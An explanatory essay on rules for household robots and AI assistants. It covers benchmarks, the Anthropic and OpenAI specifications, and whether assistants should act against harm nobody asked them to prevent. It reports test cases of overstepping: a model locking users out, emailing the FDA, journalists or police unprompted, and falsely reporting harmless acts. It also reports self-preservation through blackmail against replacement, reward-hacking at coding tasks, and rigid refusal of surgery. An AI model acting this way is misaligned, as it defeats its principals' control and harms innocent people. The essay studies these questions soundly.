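Asimov's Laws do better than one might expect of rules written for fiction, but under normal conditions they add only 1.5 points on the ASIMOV Benchmark. On the benchmark's hospital questions, Gemini scored 87.6% with the Laws and 89.7% with no rules, while GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better with the Laws. With six generated rules, Gemini scored 94.7%.

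The gain on the science fiction questions looks much larger, at 11.6 points, but the model without rules was given a vaguer question. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this put it at a disadvantage, so some of the gain probably comes from the difference in wording.

Long, specific rules helped most when the prompt reversed the model's values. Applying "do not exit the fenced area" requires no judgement about what is good, but applying "do what is best for humanity" does. With the latter as its one-line constitution, the model scored 91.0% on the science fiction questions normally and 44.4% with its values reversed. But the 128 amended rules in the table run to about 309,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and few owners would read that much before using a robot at home.

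Amending the rules can also bring back the problem a designer was trying to avoid. In one example, a robot that strictly follows the First Law refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it would have to cut the patient. The proposed amendment lets it operate to "minimize harm". That is sensible for surgery, but if there is no limit on whose harm the robot considers, it could use the same exception to break someone's arm for the benefit of two strangers.

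Some of the generated rules are closer to the emergency rule for Harriet's kitchen. One is to report safety hazards to the appropriate authorities, and another is to activate emergency systems or seek help if a situation becomes unsafe. A third is to deal with potential problems, but only those "related to my tasks". In one test, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model objected, citing a rule about fire hazards, and proposed turning the stove off first.

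Rules in plain English still leave plenty open to interpretation. In a live demonstration, a model checking instructions against a generated constitution flagged cutting a banana and cutting an egg, classing the banana as fragile and the egg as a living thing.

These scores measure whether a model's verdict on a written choice matches the verdicts of a small group of people. They don't measure what a robot does while washing up, or whether it would notice the stove. Both papers describe their constitutions as research material, unsuitable for any use that needs a safety guarantee.

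The exact wording may also matter less than the table suggests. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) had a small language model check its own answers against Asimov's Laws while it was learning to cheat at coding tasks, which can make a model behave badly in general. The checks kept its other behaviour from getting worse. Asking "what would Jesus do?", or what a reasonable law-abiding person would do, worked about as well. This suggests that the model relied mostly on what it had already learned about right and wrong, though the experiment tested a text model, not a robot.

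### What do household models choose?

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) looks at household decisions where no option is clearly best. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor before somebody slips, or try to comfort her.

To build the scenes, Han and colleagues took details of real people from a survey covering 64 countries, added a room and a time of day, and used language models to invent a situation. The models then proposed 17 possible actions, each favouring a different value, and described how each person affected might react. A model then used those reactions to identify which value each action put first. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's point of view. Automatic checks and one researcher's review of the images, which took about 30 hours, cut the 16,000 scenes to 8,707, with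 59,612 actions in total.

The study tested ten models that roboticists use, most of them small, and left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. When the models could choose freely, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and gave little weight to privacy.

The researchers then told each model which value to put first. When the model would have favoured that value anyway, it picked a matching action 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. When it would have favoured a different value, it picked a matching action only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. So if one of these robots would otherwise have favoured something else, Harriet's instruction to put her privacy first would make almost no difference.

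The models' difficulty in matching actions to values explains this apparent disobedience better than a tendency to rank harm above orders. They often failed to recognise which value an action served, and even when they did, they picked a matching action only 16% to 29% of the time. When Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on their scenes, its accuracy on the conflicting instructions rose from 18% to 78%, so the failure was largely due to a lack of relevant training.

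The results are less informative about what happens when safety conflicts with an order. Han and colleagues rank each value against all the others together, which doesn't show how often a model put safety ahead of the owner's command. Commands were also rare, at 3.6% of the available actions, compared with 27% for safety. The automatic checks had removed actions that ignored a serious danger, so the conflicts that remained were fairly mild. Every scene involves only people with a direct stake in what the robot does next, so no robot had the option of leaving to help people elsewhere, such as in Somalia.

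### Limits on home robots

Robots that people can buy have simpler limits. Many robot vacuum cleaners let owners draw no-go zones on a map, and a machine that can only vacuum and mop needs no rules against other tasks, such as cooking. General-purpose robots need more limits. The robotics company 1X, which began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, said owners could set no-go areas and that, if the owner approved, a remote human operator could guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. These controls limit where NEO works and, to some extent, how, but 1X intends its range of tasks to grow.

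Safety standards mostly address harm the robot itself might cause. ISO 13482 (2014), the international standard for personal care robots, requires makers to assess hazards such as collisions, batteries and wrong decisions by the robot. A robot could meet such a standard and still keep vacuuming during a fire it didn't cause.

### Harm that nobody asked the assistant to prevent

Companies that make AI assistants have had to address this question more directly, because an assistant with access to email can reach almost anybody. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to take "special responsibility for not itself causing harm". It distinguishes this from intervening to prevent harms that nobody has asked Claude to address, and thinks Claude's role should put many limits on such interventions.

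The constitution's few absolute bans work like the constraints on Harriet's robot: Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. For example, Claude must never help with a bioweapons attack, but the ban doesn't require it to prevent one. Claude also has a small duty to help when somebody's life is at risk. It should give basic safety information or point the person to the emergency services, even when a business has set it up to discuss something else.

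Anthropic also wants Claude, for now, to essentially rule out reporting serious wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. It accepts that such reporting could be right in principle once Claude has tried everything else, but it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet. Claude can still object, suggest an alternative or refuse to continue.

OpenAI took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The assistant could use the company's aim of benefiting humanity to interpret its instructions, but it could pursue that aim directly only if someone told it to. A later 2025 version named whistleblowing and vigilantism among the goals a model must not adopt for itself. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. One of them is harm minimisation, but the foundation is faithfulness to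 human intent, according to the company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Harm minimisation is therefore one consideration among several, whereas a robot with open-ended harm minimisation would have it as its whole objective.

Microsoft AI intends its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). That ranking would stop a model from breaking its limits to rescue a stranger, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the model should raise the alarm. Microsoft AI has also said it wants systems that are "problem-oriented"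 and "tend towards the domain specific", which would limit the goals a system pursues as well as the means it uses.

### What have models done?

Models don't always follow a company's written rules. The best-known case of a model intervening beyond its task predates Anthropic's January 2026 constitution. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's testing, reports that the model frequently took drastic action when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, had access to a command line, and had been told something like "take initiative". It locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police.

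In one example, the model was working for a fictional drug company and found what looked like faked clinical trial data. It wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration without asking anyone at the company. Its instructions had encouraged it to act boldly and follow its conscience, so this isn't how the model would behave in ordinary use. Anthropic thought such interventions might be appropriate in principle, but warned that they could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

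Later tests suggest this danger is real. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test other models in simulated situations, and tried it on 14 models. Some tried to report wrongdoing that the scenario explicitly presented as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than any consistent drive to minimise harm.

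This problem differs from Robbie's, because Robbie compares the harms correctly. A model that reports sugar in candy is reacting to a memo that reads like a cover-up, and nobody would be safer if the report succeeded. Limiting the scope of the model's objective might not help, because the model may not be trying to minimise harm at all.

Other kinds of overreach have nothing to do with preventing harm. The same system card reports that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a test where it learned that an engineer was about to replace it, which protected only the model. The agents that edited the wrong calendar entries in *Task Success Is Not Enough* were mostly careless. In HomeLoop, a model turned off the stove while a resident was cooking, which is the closest household parallel to the reports to the authorities. All these cases come from tests, many of them designed to provoke the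 behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Are the limits too narrow?

The strongest reason to keep the limits narrow is the number of mistakes a single model could make. Suppose an assistant reads ten million company files, and one in 10,000 contains evidence of fraud. If it spots 90% of the frauds and wrongly suspects 0.1% of the other files, it makes 900 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. Every copy of a model has the same blind spots, so they could all repeat a false accusation that a human accountant would make once. Someone who discovers those blind spots could also plant documents to get an innocent rival reported.

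An assistant also often has less information than an employee would. It may have access to only one folder and no way to find out that the company's lawyers are already investigating. An employee can ask a colleague, wait a month or look for more evidence, but an assistant may have to decide before the conversation ends.

The case against narrow limits is that they fail when the person giving the instructions is causing the harm. If Claude notices a dangerous dosing error in a spreadsheet, telling the user will usually fix it. But if the user is hiding the error from patients, telling the user achieves nothing, and if Claude refuses to continue, someone else may simply finish the spreadsheet. Anthropic concedes that ruling out unauthorised reports can mean that Claude falls short of what an exemplary professional would do. Some people could die as a result, even though the rule also prevents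 many false accusations.

Even if the current limits look too narrow in some cases, it doesn't follow that models should decide for themselves when to call the police. A hospital could give its assistant a channel to the safety officer and tell all staff that the assistant will use it. Reporting the dosing error would then be part of the assistant's job, someone with more information could check the report, and a false alarm would waste an hour of the officer's time. This doesn't help if the safety officer is involved, or if the organisation never sets up a channel. But it would cover many of these cases without relying on the model's judgement about when to break the limits.

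The AutoRT rules were reasonable for a similar reason. The robots could ignore a fire because a person was normally watching them and could deal with it. A household robot may be the only one able to notice smoke at night, when everyone is asleep. The ban on handling people or electrical equipment might still be wise for a clumsy one-armed robot, but its owner would want it to be able to shout and phone the fire brigade.
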